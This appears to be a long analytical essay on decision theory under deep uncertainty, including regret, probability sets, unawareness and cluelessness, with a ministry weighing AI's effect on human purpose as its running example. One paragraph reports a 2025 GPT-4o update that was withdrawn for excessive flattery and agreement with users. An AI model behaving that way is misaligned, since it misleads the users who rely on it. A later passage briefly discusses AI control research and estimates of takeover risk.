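Minimax regret has become popular with economists who study public policy. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes minimax, usually with regret as the loss, as the most widely used approach in theoretical work on policy choice since 2004. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes earlier research by Manski and others that used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, when any of six climate models might be correct.

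Minimax regret tends to favour compromises. If a planner must choose between two treatments for a population and doesn't know which is better, giving everyone the same one risks a very large mistake. Manski shows that a planner who follows minimax regret splits the population between the two. Some people will certainly get the worse treatment, but the largest possible mistake is smaller. The share given the second treatment is the largest regret of the first divided by the sum of both largest regrets.

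For A and B, the formula would put 25 / (25 + 20), or about 56 per cent, of the money into protecting purpose. If each euro did the same amount of good, the largest regret would be about 11. C's largest regret is slightly lower, at 10, because the first euros spent do more good than later ones.

The standard objection to minimax regret is that its choice can depend on an option nobody wants. Suppose an official proposes option D, a public job for every adult, which the ministry would pay for by closing most other services. D gives 0 if neither harm occurs, 0 after a severe side effect and 75 after a severe erosion of purpose. The best possible result in the erosion state is now 75 instead of 45, so the regrets change:

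| Option | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 55 |
| B | 20 | **30** |
| C | **10** | 40 |
| D | – | 90 |

Adding D moves the ministry from C to B, although D comes last and the original figures have not changed. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that people have recognised this weakness since Savage's original paper. Luce and Raiffa quote the statistician Herman Chernoff, who thought it very serious. Adding D would not change the order of the other three under equal weights, maximin or Hurwicz's rule.

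A new option can be a good reason to change one's mind if it provides information about the existing options. In a story from Luce and Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak. He orders salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak. The waiter then tells him that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man hates both, but he changes his order to steak because he thinks only good restaurants serve such things. The ministry has no such reason to change its mind, because D provides no information about whether AI will erode people's sense of purpose.

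A defender could say that D shows how much of the damage was avoidable. If D were not an option, a ministry that chose C could tell people in the erosion state that no other choice would have given them more than 10 extra points. With D available, it would have to admit that another choice would have given them 40. But the ministry would never have chosen D, and it seems odd to reproach it for passing D over.

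*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option cannot change the regret ranking. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a slightly broader condition, under which an option that is never strictly the best in any state must not affect the choice among the others. D affects the choice here only because it beats B in the erosion state. The ministry could therefore remove unacceptable options before calculating regrets, provided it does so openly and for reasons that don't depend on the result.

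Dominitz and Manski are less troubled by such inconsistencies. They want decision theory to improve actual decisions, and they contrast this with theories that value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. On this view, a ministry that has three options needn't care what it would do with four. This is persuasive for a doctor with a fixed list of treatments, but less so for a ministry, where officials and lobbyists help to write the list. Somebody who favours B could propose D just to make B win.

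One apparent solution is to compare options two at a time, so that a third can't interfere. Luce and Raiffa show that this can go round in a circle, much like the relevance view of small and large claims. In their example, three options give these results:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 2 | 10 |

When X is compared with Y, X's largest regret is 5 and Y's is 10, so X wins. Y beats Z with a largest regret of 6 against 8, and Z beats X with 5 against 9, so each option loses to one of the others.

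Regret is also hard to interpret, as *Producing Policy Recommendations* concedes. Chernoff questioned whether falling from 5 to 3 is as regrettable as falling from 11 to 9. If the ministry thinks that losses hurt more when people are already badly off, it should adjust the welfare figures to reflect this before calculating regret.

### How many states are there?

Equal weights looks like the most neutral rule, but it depends on how the ministry divides up the possibilities. The table has one column for severe erosion of purpose. An official could reasonably replace it with three columns, for erosion through work, through culture and through delegated decisions. If each has the same welfare figures as the original column, the averages over five states are:

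- A: (90 + 60 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 5 = 42
- B: (70 + 40 + 45 + 45 + 45) / 5 = 49
- C: (80 + 50 + 35 + 35 + 35) / 5 = 47

B now wins and A comes last. The official has learned nothing more about AI, but adding columns has raised the probability of erosion from a third to three fifths. As Maskin (1979) points out, there are many ways to describe nature, so the same world could be divided into many different lists of states. The other three rules still give the same rankings, because repeating a column doesn't change any option's best outcome, worst outcome or largest regret.

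Defenders of equal weights reply that the states will not seem equally likely under every description, so the ministry should look for one that makes them seem so. This is reasonable for a die, whose six faces are alike. But for AI, the ministry would have to judge which states are equally likely, and the rule was supposed to spare it from judging probabilities. Luce and Raiffa think the reply is weak until somebody explains what "equally likely" means in practice.

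Merging identical columns before taking the average doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the ministry merges the three erosion columns and chooses A. Somebody then proposes a mediocre programme that does different amounts of good depending on whether the erosion comes through work, culture or delegated decisions. The three columns are no longer identical, so the ministry has to separate them again, and B overtakes A. As with minimax regret, adding a mediocre option can change how the rule ranks the others.

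Equal weights still has a strong theoretical defence. Luce and Raiffa report a proof by Chernoff that it is the only rule to satisfy a list of conditions, most of which look harmless. One is that the labels on the states shouldn't matter. But the defence depends on accepting those conditions, and they leave out one that equal weights fails, which is that merging identical columns should make no difference.

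### Using a range of probabilities

A Bayesian would say that the ministry should settle on a probability. A famous argument for this, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* traces to Savage, is that anyone whose choices meet a set of reasonable conditions must act as though they were maximising expected utility with some set of subjective probabilities. Manski answers that these probabilities only describe a pattern of choices and need not reflect reality. Savage's argument gives the ministry a reason to be consistent, but no way to decide whether the chance of erosion is 20 per cent or 60.

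The ministry may still know something. Suppose its advisers disagree about the chance of severe erosion, but all of them put it between 20 and 60 per cent. A *set of probabilities* keeps this whole range and treats every figure in it as permissible. If p is the probability of severe erosion, and the ministry splits the rest equally between the other two states, the expected welfare of each option is:

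- A: 75 − 55p
- B: 55 − 10p
- C: 65 − 30p

A is best when p is below 0.4, C between 0.4 and 0.5, and B above 0.5. The advisers' range for p includes values in all three intervals, so the ministry needs another rule to choose an option.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility*. Under this rule, the ministry finds each option's lowest expected welfare anywhere in the range and chooses the option where this figure is highest. All three options do worst at p = 0.6, where A gives 42, C gives 47 and B gives 49, so the ministry would choose B.

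The most pessimistic adviser alone determines the choice. If she lowered her figure from 60 per cent to 45, the ministry would switch to C, and at 35 per cent it would switch to A. The others could give any figure below hers without affecting the result. The rule's defenders would say that a public body that can't tell which adviser is right shouldn't rely on the optimistic ones. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) lists ambiguity aversion, roughly a preference for hedging when probabilities are unclear, among the conditions behind the rule, so a ministry without that preference has no reason to adopt it.

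The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, is more permissive. It allows any option that has the highest expected welfare for at least one probability in the set. Here it rules out the public jobs programme, D, which would be best only if p were above about 0.65. It allows A, B and C, which reflects the ministry's uncertainty but doesn't help it choose among them.

Levi's rule can also forbid a compromise. Suppose C gave 30 points after an erosion of purpose instead of 35. It would then never have the highest expected welfare, because A would beat it at low values of p, B would beat it at high ones, and these ranges would together cover every value of p. E-admissibility would therefore exclude C. Minimax regret would still select it, since its largest regret would be 15, compared with 20 for B and 25 for A. Whether this counts against Levi's rule or against minimax regret depends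 on whether it can be reasonable to choose an option that is not the best under any probabilities. People who hedge their investments often do something similar, because they prefer a certain small shortfall to the risk of a large one.

Regret can also be combined with a range of probabilities. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) measures an option's regret as the largest expected loss from keeping it instead of switching to another. With p between 0.2 and 0.6, this is 7 for A, 11 for B and 5 for C, so the ministry would choose C.

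If A and B were the only options, A would win, and the ministry would also choose A if it assumed the midpoint of the range, 0.4. Dominitz and Manski describe the same result for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating her aggressively when the chance of illness lies somewhere between two figures. Critics may feel that using the rule amounts to assuming a single probability, though that probability at least depends on both ends of the range, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses only the pessimistic end.

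Evidence can still settle the choice if it narrows the range enough. If further research convinced every adviser that p was between 0.2 and 0.35, all three methods would recommend A. Plain maximin would still recommend B, because it doesn't use probabilities. But Dominitz and Manski explain that a set of probabilities covers only the states already on the list, so it can't represent doubt about whether the list is complete.

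### Changing the scale

The rules also react differently to disagreement about how bad a loss of purpose is. Suppose a new minister thinks the table exaggerates it and halves the losses in the erosion column, measured from 100. A's loss falls from 80 to 40, so A rises from 20 to 60. B rises from 45 to 72.5, and C from 35 to 67.5.

| Option | Worst outcome, before | Worst outcome, after | Largest regret, before | Largest regret, after |
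|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | **60** | 25 | 12.5 |
| B | **40** | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 35 | 50 | **10** | **10** |

Maximin switches from B, which devotes all spending to purpose, to A, which devotes none to it. Minimax regret still selects C. In this table, maximin stops selecting B if the minister reduces the erosion losses by as little as a tenth, while minimax regret selects C unless she cuts them by more than 60 per cent or more than doubles them.

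The difference arises because maximin compares levels of welfare across states. Applying it requires knowing whether people are worse off after a severe side effect under B or after an erosion of purpose under C, the kind of comparison philosophers and economists find hardest. Minimax regret requires comparing only the sizes of the gaps between options, which is still demanding but leaves more room for error in this example.

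Halving the losses is a small change by the standards of this subject. In the point-year calculation, assuming that people adapt to their loss of purpose after ten years instead of twenty would be enough. Someone who thinks meaning depends entirely on how fulfilled people feel might reduce the losses much further. The ministry's choice of rule and scale can therefore determine its priorities before anyone collects evidence about AI.

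### Can the ministry combine the rules?

Since the rules give different rankings, the ministry might combine them by majority. Equal weights ranks the options A, C, B. Maximin ranks them B, C, A, and minimax regret ranks them C, B, A. C ranks above each of the other options under two of the three rules, so it looks like a fair compromise.

Luce and Raiffa warn against this method. They give a table of three options in which a majority of three rules (maximin, equal weights and a version of Hurwicz's rule) ranks the first option above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. Even without such a cycle, the result depends on which rules are included. If the ministry replaced minimax regret with Hurwicz's rule and an optimistic h of 0.8, A would win.

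No cleverer rule will pass every test, because some of the tests conflict. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied which conditions the various rules satisfy. Luce and Raiffa set out a later version of his results, and four of his conditions are enough to separate the four rules:

| Condition | Rules that fail it |
|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't change the order of the others | Minimax regret |
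| Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | Maximin and Hurwicz's rule |
| Repeating a column changes nothing | Equal weights |
| Tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than choosing either | Hurwicz's rule, if h is above 0 |

Hurwicz's rule fails the last condition because a coin toss averages the two options' welfare in each state, which can lower the best outcome.

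The ministry can still choose a rule by asking which rule's failure would do it the most harm. If lobbyists can add proposals to the list, minimax regret is risky unless somebody screens the proposals first. Equal weighting is a poor choice when officials can redraw the categories, as they easily could with a harm as loosely defined as the erosion of purpose. Maximin is hard to defend while people disagree so much about how bad that erosion would be. The ministry should publish its chosen rule before filling in the table, since anyone who has seen the figures can pick a rule to suit the option they already prefer.

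## How can harms nobody has foreseen be counted?

The decision rules compare options only in the states the ministry has listed, and an unforeseen side effect is by definition not on the list. The ministry can't examine such a harm in advance, but it can study how earlier technologies surprised the people who adopted them.

### Earlier surprises

The European Environment Agency collected many examples of unforeseen harms in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013). One is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors began giving to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers in Boston reported on eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 women without the disease. A doctor in 1950 might have worried about the mother or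 the birth, but had little reason to list cancer in the daughter twenty years later as a risk.

Another example is tributyltin (TBT), an ingredient in paints that kill barnacles and other creatures on ships' hulls. Its makers didn't expect that a few billionths of a gram per litre would make female sea snails grow penises, which stopped many of them from breeding. TBT also deformed the shells of oysters in Arcachon Bay, and France banned the paints on small boats in 1982.

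Many of the agency's other cases were foreseen. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, decades before governments restricted it. People knew about that harm and ignored it, so a ministry that counted every case as an unforeseen side effect would overestimate how common such effects are.

Recent AI cases are less clear-cut than DES. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly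 off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery.

Researchers had written about flattery by language models for years, but it was missing from the list of harms that OpenAI used for this release. Experts had also already described the kind of incident that occurred in OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. In both cases, a known danger appeared where the company thought its checks were adequate. A ministry with a long list of AI harms can likewise fail to see that one of them applies to the decision it is making.

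These cases don't show how often new technologies cause unforeseen harm. The agency chose its examples largely because they had gone badly, so harmless inventions such as the zip fastener are missing, as are unforeseen benefits. Aspirin, for example, was sold as a painkiller for decades before trials showed that it could help prevent heart attacks.

The cases do support the more modest conclusions that competent, careful people can overlook a serious harm and that the harm can take decades to appear. It took about thirty years for DES and more than forty for the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. Companies have sold AI assistants to the public for only a few years, so the fact that few such surprises have appeared so far is weak evidence that few will come.

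### Unawareness

A person is *unaware* of a possibility if she doesn't have it in mind at all, which is different from having it in mind but not knowing its probability. A hospital manager who wonders how likely a data leak is can ask a security expert. But if it has never occurred to her that booking software might stop nurses from talking to each other, she won't think to ask anyone about it.

As Manski explains, standard decision theory assumes that people consider only the possibilities on their list. Ordinary learning doesn't add new possibilities to that list. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes a possibility's probability by multiplying it by a number that reflects how well the possibility fits the evidence. A possibility that starts with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however strong the evidence.

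Dominitz and Manski give an example from economics. Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent wanted to explain why the US Federal Reserve was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s. They modelled the bank as weighing three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards, but economists had not yet developed two of them at that date. Cogley and Sargent gave each of those two a starting probability of 1 per cent. A real central banker in 1959 couldn't have done so, because he wouldn't have known about the two theories.

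Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer a theory of how beliefs should change when somebody discovers a new possibility. Probability moves to the new state from the old ones in proportion, so the old states keep their relative likelihoods. If P is the probability before the discovery and P′ the probability after it, then for any two old states s and t:

P′(s) / P′(t) = P(s) / P(t)

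For the hospital, with invented figures, the change might look like this:

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No trouble | 70% | 56% |
| Wrong bookings | 20% | 16% |
| Data leak | 10% | 8% |
| Mistakes because nurses stop talking | – | 20% |

Wrong bookings are still twice as likely as a data leak. Karni and Vierø distinguish between discovering new consequences, new actions, and new links between actions and consequences. The hospital manager already knew about the software and about nursing mistakes but had never connected them, so this discovery is a new link.

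Keeping the old proportions is sensible if the discovery has no bearing on the old states, but sometimes it does. The manager may realise that nurses also used their conversations to catch wrong bookings, which makes wrong bookings more likely relative to a data leak. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise this kind of objection in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). A defender can reply that the manager has both added a state, which should leave the proportions unchanged, and learned something about bookings, which Bayes' rule can handle. This reply saves the rule of keeping the old proportions, but makes it less useful for real discoveries, which usually bring other information too.

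The rule also doesn't determine whether the manager should give the new state a probability of 2 per cent or 20. Most importantly for the ministry, it applies only after the discovery. A later paper by Karni and Vierø (2016) covers people who expect to discover something they can't yet imagine. In its model, they assign a probability to making such a discovery and a utility to consequences that nobody can describe and that may not exist.

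Both numbers come from the person's choices. If a minister would pay a great deal to avoid an unfamiliar technology, the theory represents her as thinking that a discovery is likely or that it would be very bad. This describes her level of worry consistently but doesn't show whether it is justified.

### Arguing from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin (2013) show in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that the standard logic of belief doesn't allow a person to believe she has overlooked something, though it seems obvious that a sensible person can. In that logic, believing a claim means finding it true in every situation one considers possible. A person is aware of every situation she considers, so she can't find a possibility she is unaware of in any of them.

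Grant and Quiggin argue that people conclude by induction that there are possibilities they haven't thought of, just as they expect the sun to rise. A claim has inductive support if it turned out to be true at some time and never turned out to be false. This claim meets the condition because everyone has discovered possibilities that had not occurred to them before. Grant and Quiggin add that people also see others overlook things, and have no good reason to consider themselves an exception.

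This standard is easy to meet, since a single past surprise is enough. It also supports the same claim about a new bicycle bell as about AI. Grant and Quiggin therefore let people judge that the list is complete enough for practical purposes for some familiar actions, which others have taken many times and understand well. The ministry still needs to decide which of its actions fit that description.

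In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), Grant and Quiggin argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only known risks will systematically underestimate the harm from poorly understood options. A cautious rule that favours well-understood options can correct this bias.

The hospital example illustrates their model. The software would save time worth 10 points, and its known faults would do 4 points of harm on average. The hospital could first do a study to look for hazards that nobody has thought of, which would subtract 1 point. On the hospital's own figures, buying the software immediately is worth 6 points and doing the study first is worth 5. The study looks like a waste because the figures count only the known faults and give no value to finding others. For this reason, an analyst who ranks spending by expected harm will always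 undervalue the search for unforeseen hazards.

Grant and Quiggin compare two rules that could correct this. Both require a *secure option*, one that no surprise can affect. In this example, the secure option is to keep the old appointment book, which counts as 0.

- The strong rule excludes every option that is open to bad surprises. The hospital keeps its appointment book.
- The modified rule allows such an option if the hospital can add a fallback that limits the loss. The hospital does the study and then buys the software unless the study finds a serious hazard.

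The strong rule excludes even the study, because a study that found a hazard would leave the hospital 1 point worse off than doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin think this is too conservative. Under the modified rule, the hospital gets 5 points if there is no hazard and loses 1 if there is. If the chance of a hazard is q, the expected result is 5(1 − q) − q, or 5 − 6q, which is better than the appointment book if q is below about 83 per cent. They prove that the modified rule does better than the strong one if a bad surprise is less likely than not and the loss from the fallback is small enough.

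The hospital doesn't know q, so it can't do this sum. Grant and Quiggin call a rule *ecologically rational* if someone who knew all the hazards would see that it does better on average. The hospital can only guess whether a rule meets this standard, based on how well it has worked in similar cases.

The model also assumes that the study will reveal the hazard. A year's trial on a few wards might well show that nurses were making more mistakes, but no one-year trial of DES could have found a cancer that took two decades to develop.

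The argument depends most on the premise that most surprises are bad. There are two reasons to believe it, apart from the agency's selectively collected cases. A company that sells booking software will look hard for its benefits and advertise them, but has much less reason to look for harms, so the benefits will tend to be on the list already and the remaining surprises are more likely to be harmful. People have also spent years adjusting hospitals, schools and families until they work tolerably well, so an accidental change is more likely to disrupt them than improve them. This second reason is weak for arrangements that work badly. If nurses in one hospital had used the gaps between appointments mainly to bully a colleague, losing the gaps could have been a pleasant surprise.

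### A state for everything else

Dominitz and Manski propose a method that, unlike Grant and Quiggin's rules, accounts for how large a surprise might be. They add a *residual state*, written r, to the list to stand for everything nobody has thought of. The economist Mark Machina had suggested a similar catch-all, labelled "none of the above", whose consequences would be very ill-defined.

Dominitz and Manski then give every state, including r, a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, written μ. The term comes from the theory of fuzzy sets, in which a man of average height might belong partly to the set of tall men. A state with a membership of 0 is impossible, and the higher a state's membership, the more it should influence the decision.

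Memberships look like probabilities but need not add up to 1. A ministry could give severe erosion of purpose a membership of 1, a severe side effect of a known kind 0.8, and the residual state 0.3. If it later became more worried about surprises, it could raise the residual state's membership, r, to 0.7 without changing the others. If these were probabilities, raising one would require lowering another.

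They use memberships to weight two familiar rules, with w(a, s) as before:

- The *weighted sum* selects the option with the highest total of μ(s) × w(a, s) over all states.
- *Weighted regret* multiplies an option's regret in each state by μ(s). It selects the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

They don't recommend weighting maximin the same way. If every option has positive welfare in every state, multiplying the welfare in an impossible state by its membership of 0 gives 0. That becomes every option's worst result, so all the options tie because of a state that can't happen.

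This still leaves the problem that nobody knows how well an option would do in r. Economists who study incomplete contracts have sometimes put a probability distribution on it. Dominitz and Manski ask for less, namely a lowest and a highest figure for how much better one option would do than the other. Call these L and H, and suppose that a risky option leads a safe one in every listed state, while the safe one leads in r by between L and H. Let M be the risky option's total weighted lead over the listed states. The conditions are then:

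- Under the weighted sum, the risky option wins if M is at least μ(r) × H, and the safe option wins if M is at most μ(r) × L. Between these two values there is no order.
- Under weighted regret, the safe option wins if μ(r) × H is at least as large as the risky option's largest weighted lead in any single listed state.

Suppose the risky option is the hospital's new software and the safe one is its appointment book. The software works as promised in the first of the two listed states and makes some wrong bookings in the second. After weighting, the software leads by 10 points in the first state and by 2 in the second, so M is 12. In r, the appointment book does better by 20 to 80 points, and r has a membership of 0.3.

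The weighted advantage of the appointment book in r is therefore between 0.3 × 20 = 6 and 0.3 × 80 = 24. The software's lead of 12 falls within that range, so the weighted sum can't rank the two options, but weighted regret can. The hospital's largest weighted regret is 10 if it keeps the appointment book, reached if the software would have worked, and 24 if it buys the software. By that rule, it should keep the book.

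Other memberships give other results:

| Membership of r | Weighted advantage of the safe option in r | Weighted sum | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 to 8 | Risky | Risky |
| 0.14 | 2.8 to 11.2 | Risky | Safe |
| 0.3 | 6 to 24 | No order | Safe |
| 0.7 | 14 to 56 | Safe | Safe |

At 0.14 the two rules give different rankings. The weighted sum adds the software's two leads, and their total of 12 is more than 11.2. Weighted regret compares 11.2 with only the larger lead, 10, which is less.

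An official could manipulate equal weights by splitting a state into several columns, and memberships make this problem worse. If the official divides "the software works" into success in clinics and success on wards, and gives each the original lead and membership, M rises from 12 to 22. Even at a membership of 0.7, the weighted sum would then give no order instead of choosing the appointment book. The probabilities of the two halves would have to add up to the original probability, but their memberships don't have to add up to the original membership. Weighted regret stays the same because the largest single lead is still 10.

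Weighted regret is weak in a different way, because it depends heavily on H. At a membership of 0.3, it selects the appointment book only if H is at least 33. Since r has no content, how bad it could be has no obvious limit, and whoever imagines the worst harm can decide which option is selected by insisting on a high enough H.

### Where could the numbers come from?

Dominitz and Manski plan to ask actual decision-makers for their memberships, but they don't claim to know where people would get them, and they admit that a person may find it difficult to give one for r. In earlier work they advised people to list states realistically and leave out nothing credible. They now call that advice too loose because the word "credible" is itself vague.

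A minister could find her own figure by considering trade-offs. If she would accept a loss of at most 3 points in a state with full membership to avoid losing 10 points in r, then under the weighted sum her membership for r is 0.3. This gives the number a meaning, but she would have to imagine losing 10 points through something she can't describe, and her answer might depend on the news she had read most recently.

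The ministry could instead use historical frequencies, which look more objective. It could review a hundred earlier hospital computer systems and count how many caused a serious harm that nobody had predicted. That would be worth doing, but it produces a probability, and a membership of 0.3 does not mean a 30 per cent chance. A Bayesian could fairly say that a ministry with such a count should use it as a probability. Dominitz and Manski want a method for people who can't form credible probabilities, but it isn't clear that those people would find it much easier to form credible memberships.

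But the ministry may not need an exact figure. In the hospital example, weighted regret selects the safe option once the membership of r reaches 0.125. The weighted sum selects the risky option up to 0.15 and the safe one from 0.6. An official who can't say whether the right membership is 0.3 or 0.5 doesn't have to decide, because neither rule's result changes between those values. Publishing these thresholds would be more honest than publishing one precise number and its result.

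The bounds are more promising than the memberships, because a ministry can sometimes make them true. If the hospital tries the software on two wards and keeps the appointment book everywhere else, most of the damage the software could do is limited to those wards, whatever form it takes. That is a reason for a lower H that doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the harm. Limiting a trial this way works badly for harms that spread, such as an AI-written message that people forward across the country.

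### Safe options have surprises too

The reasoning so far holds only if the safe option does better in the residual state. One objection is that responses to a danger also have unforeseen side effects. CFCs, for example, were themselves a safety measure. Another example, from the European Environment Agency's collection, is MTBE, a fuel additive that oil companies used in petrol in place of lead. It leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and in 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half of its drinking water.

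In Dominitz and Manski's method, this objection changes L. If the appointment book could do worse than the software in r, then L is negative. With a membership of 0.3 and the same leads in the listed states, the results are:

| Advantage of the safe option in r | Largest weighted regret, safe | Largest weighted regret, risky | Weighted regret | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | 10 | 24 | Safe | No order |
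| −40 to 80 | 12 | 24 | Safe | No order |
| −80 to 80 | 24 | 24 | Tie | No order |

When L is negative, the weighted sum can't select the safe option at any membership. If the bounds are the same in both directions, weighted regret stops selecting it too. The residual state therefore supports caution only if there is a reason to think one option is more open to bad surprises than the other, and adding r to the list doesn't provide one.

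Grant and Quiggin accept a version of this. Without a secure option, their strong rule might forbid everything the ministry could do, including doing nothing. But few real options are completely secure. If the ministry keeps the appointment book, a patient who would otherwise have been seen sooner could die waiting.

All options are open to surprises, but some can be more so than others, and familiarity is probably the best guide to which. Masters have trained apprentices for centuries, and governments have long kept money aside for emergencies, so most of the bad effects of both are already on the list. Nobody has comparable experience of software that takes over a large share of a society's decisions. This suggests giving r more weight when deciding how fast to introduce AI than when dividing a budget between apprenticeships and a reserve.

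The reserve has one advantage over apprenticeships in the residual state, because officials can spend it on whatever goes wrong. But money couldn't have undone the cancers caused by DES, and apprenticeships could help with some surprises too. For example, if a hidden fault forced every firm in a city to switch off its AI accounting system for a month, the firms would need people who could still do the accounts. The bounds for this comparison therefore probably run from negative to positive. If apprenticeships led in the listed states, r could reverse that lead under weighted regret, but never under the weighted sum.

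### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think unforeseen effects make almost every decision hard to evaluate. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and centuries later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Small acts change who meets whom and which children are born, so their effects can last as long as there are people. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, we seem to have no idea which acts are right.

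Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many unforeseeable effects cancel out when we decide what to do. Holding a door open for a stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might letting it close. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so we can ignore both possibilities and hold the door out of politeness.

Greaves thinks other cases are harder. In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to think one option's unforeseeable effects would be better, some reasons to think the other's would be, and no clear way to weigh them. Apprenticeships may be an example. They could preserve skills that a country badly needs after some AI failure, or leave a generation trained for trades that are about to disappear. Unlike the two possible tyrants, these possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

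When the probabilities are unknown, economists would usually use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2020) combines this approach with the *maximality rule*, which allows any option unless another is better under every probability in the set. If the indirect effects of our actions are enormous and obscure, few options will be better under every probability. Mogensen concludes that many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, conflict with reasonable assumptions about uncertainty.

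DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that unawareness makes the problem worse. Someone who wants to improve the whole future for everyone, however distant, needs a view about the catch-all, which is the set of possibilities she hasn't thought of. She might try to learn about it from the possibilities she has discovered so far, but these may be a biased sample. People who like taking action may tend to think of reasons why their projects will succeed, while cautious people may think of reasons why their projects will fail. What people discover also depends on their interests, their friends and what they happen to read.

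This is also a problem for Grant and Quiggin's induction. A person can learn from past surprises that there will be more. But she can infer that most will be bad only if the surprises she knows about are typical of those she doesn't, and DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they are.

His own example is research on *AI control*, which develops ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Such research could make companies safer or make them complacent. He estimates that working on it might change the chance of an AI takeover by anywhere from -2 to +1 percentage points. He admits that he made these figures up, and says a more precise estimate would be even more arbitrary. Even if takeover is clearly bad, we can't tell from this range whether the work helps.

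DiGiovanni asks two questions about any such project. Would changing the target improve the world? Would the project change the target in the right direction without making something else worse? The case for a project can seem strong because the answer to one question is clear, even when the answer to the other is not. For example, few people doubt that preserving skilled work would be good, but a subsidy might lead firms to relabel cheap labour as training.

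DiGiovanni concludes that, from this impartial point of view, we should suspend judgement between strategies. An online summary of the argument, also called *Cluelessness*, stresses that this doesn't mean that nothing we do matters. People can still have reasons to keep promises or look after their families. DiGiovanni also thinks that judgements about local goals depend much less on what we are unaware of.

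A ministry has a fairly local goal, since it serves one country and can reasonably concentrate on the next few decades. The argument is therefore a weaker objection to its plans than to a plan for all of history. It still applies, though, because the spread of AI through a society is unfamiliar even over twenty years.

### Replies to cluelessness

In 2026, members of the effective altruism movement held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The organisers wrote in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that the argument had so far received little public response and no definitive critique.

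*The Train to Arbitraryland*, one of the entries, asks where trust in a best guess should end. Almost everyone trusts a doctor's guess about a headache, while DiGiovanni doesn't trust anyone's guess about the whole future. There is no clear line between the two, and the essay argues that a person could be justified in judging what is impartially best in at least some contrived cases. This is a fair objection to the most sweeping version of DiGiovanni's argument. It doesn't help much with AI and human purpose, because a guess about how one will affect the other could fall on either side of the line.

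Another entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of the welfare of the whole world. The ministry could begin with the fact that an apprenticeship teaches somebody a trade, then ask what counts against it. Most people make decisions this way, and it avoids inventing figures. DiGiovanni could answer that the reasons we know may be a biased sample too. A defender of the approach would have to reply that a known reason still counts until somebody finds a better one on the other side.

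*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, gives the most developed reply. Somebody who *brackets* bases a decision on the consequences she can assess and sets aside those she can't, while accepting that the unknown effects may be huge and may not cancel out.

The paper describes two versions of bracketing. *Bottom-up bracketing* sets aside each affected person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. *Top-down bracketing* looks for the largest groups of people where it is clear which option is better for the group as a whole.

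Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree. For example, a new AI training centre would make one of two towns gain 10 points and the other lose 5, but nobody has any idea which town would gain. A third town would certainly lose 1 point. Whichever town gains, the total is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 points, so building the centre is better than not building it. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside the first two towns, because it is unclear for each whether the centre would help. Only the third town's loss remains, so building the centre ranks below not building it. Top-down bracketing can count all three towns together, which ranks building the centre higher.

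Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that the bottom-up version can reject an option that is better in every state, while the top-down version can't. Rejecting such an option is a serious defect in a rule about consequences, but some people may accept it because they care about what they can say to each person affected. In the pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) calls the bottom-up version a person-centred response to cluelessness. Its appeal resembles that of comparing people's complaints one by one.

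Both versions can also rank options in a circle, as the relevance view does. A person with circular rankings risks accepting a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of extending bracketing to a series of choices avoids this. That would protect the ministry from being exploited, but the ministry still wouldn't have a stable ranking of harms by importance.

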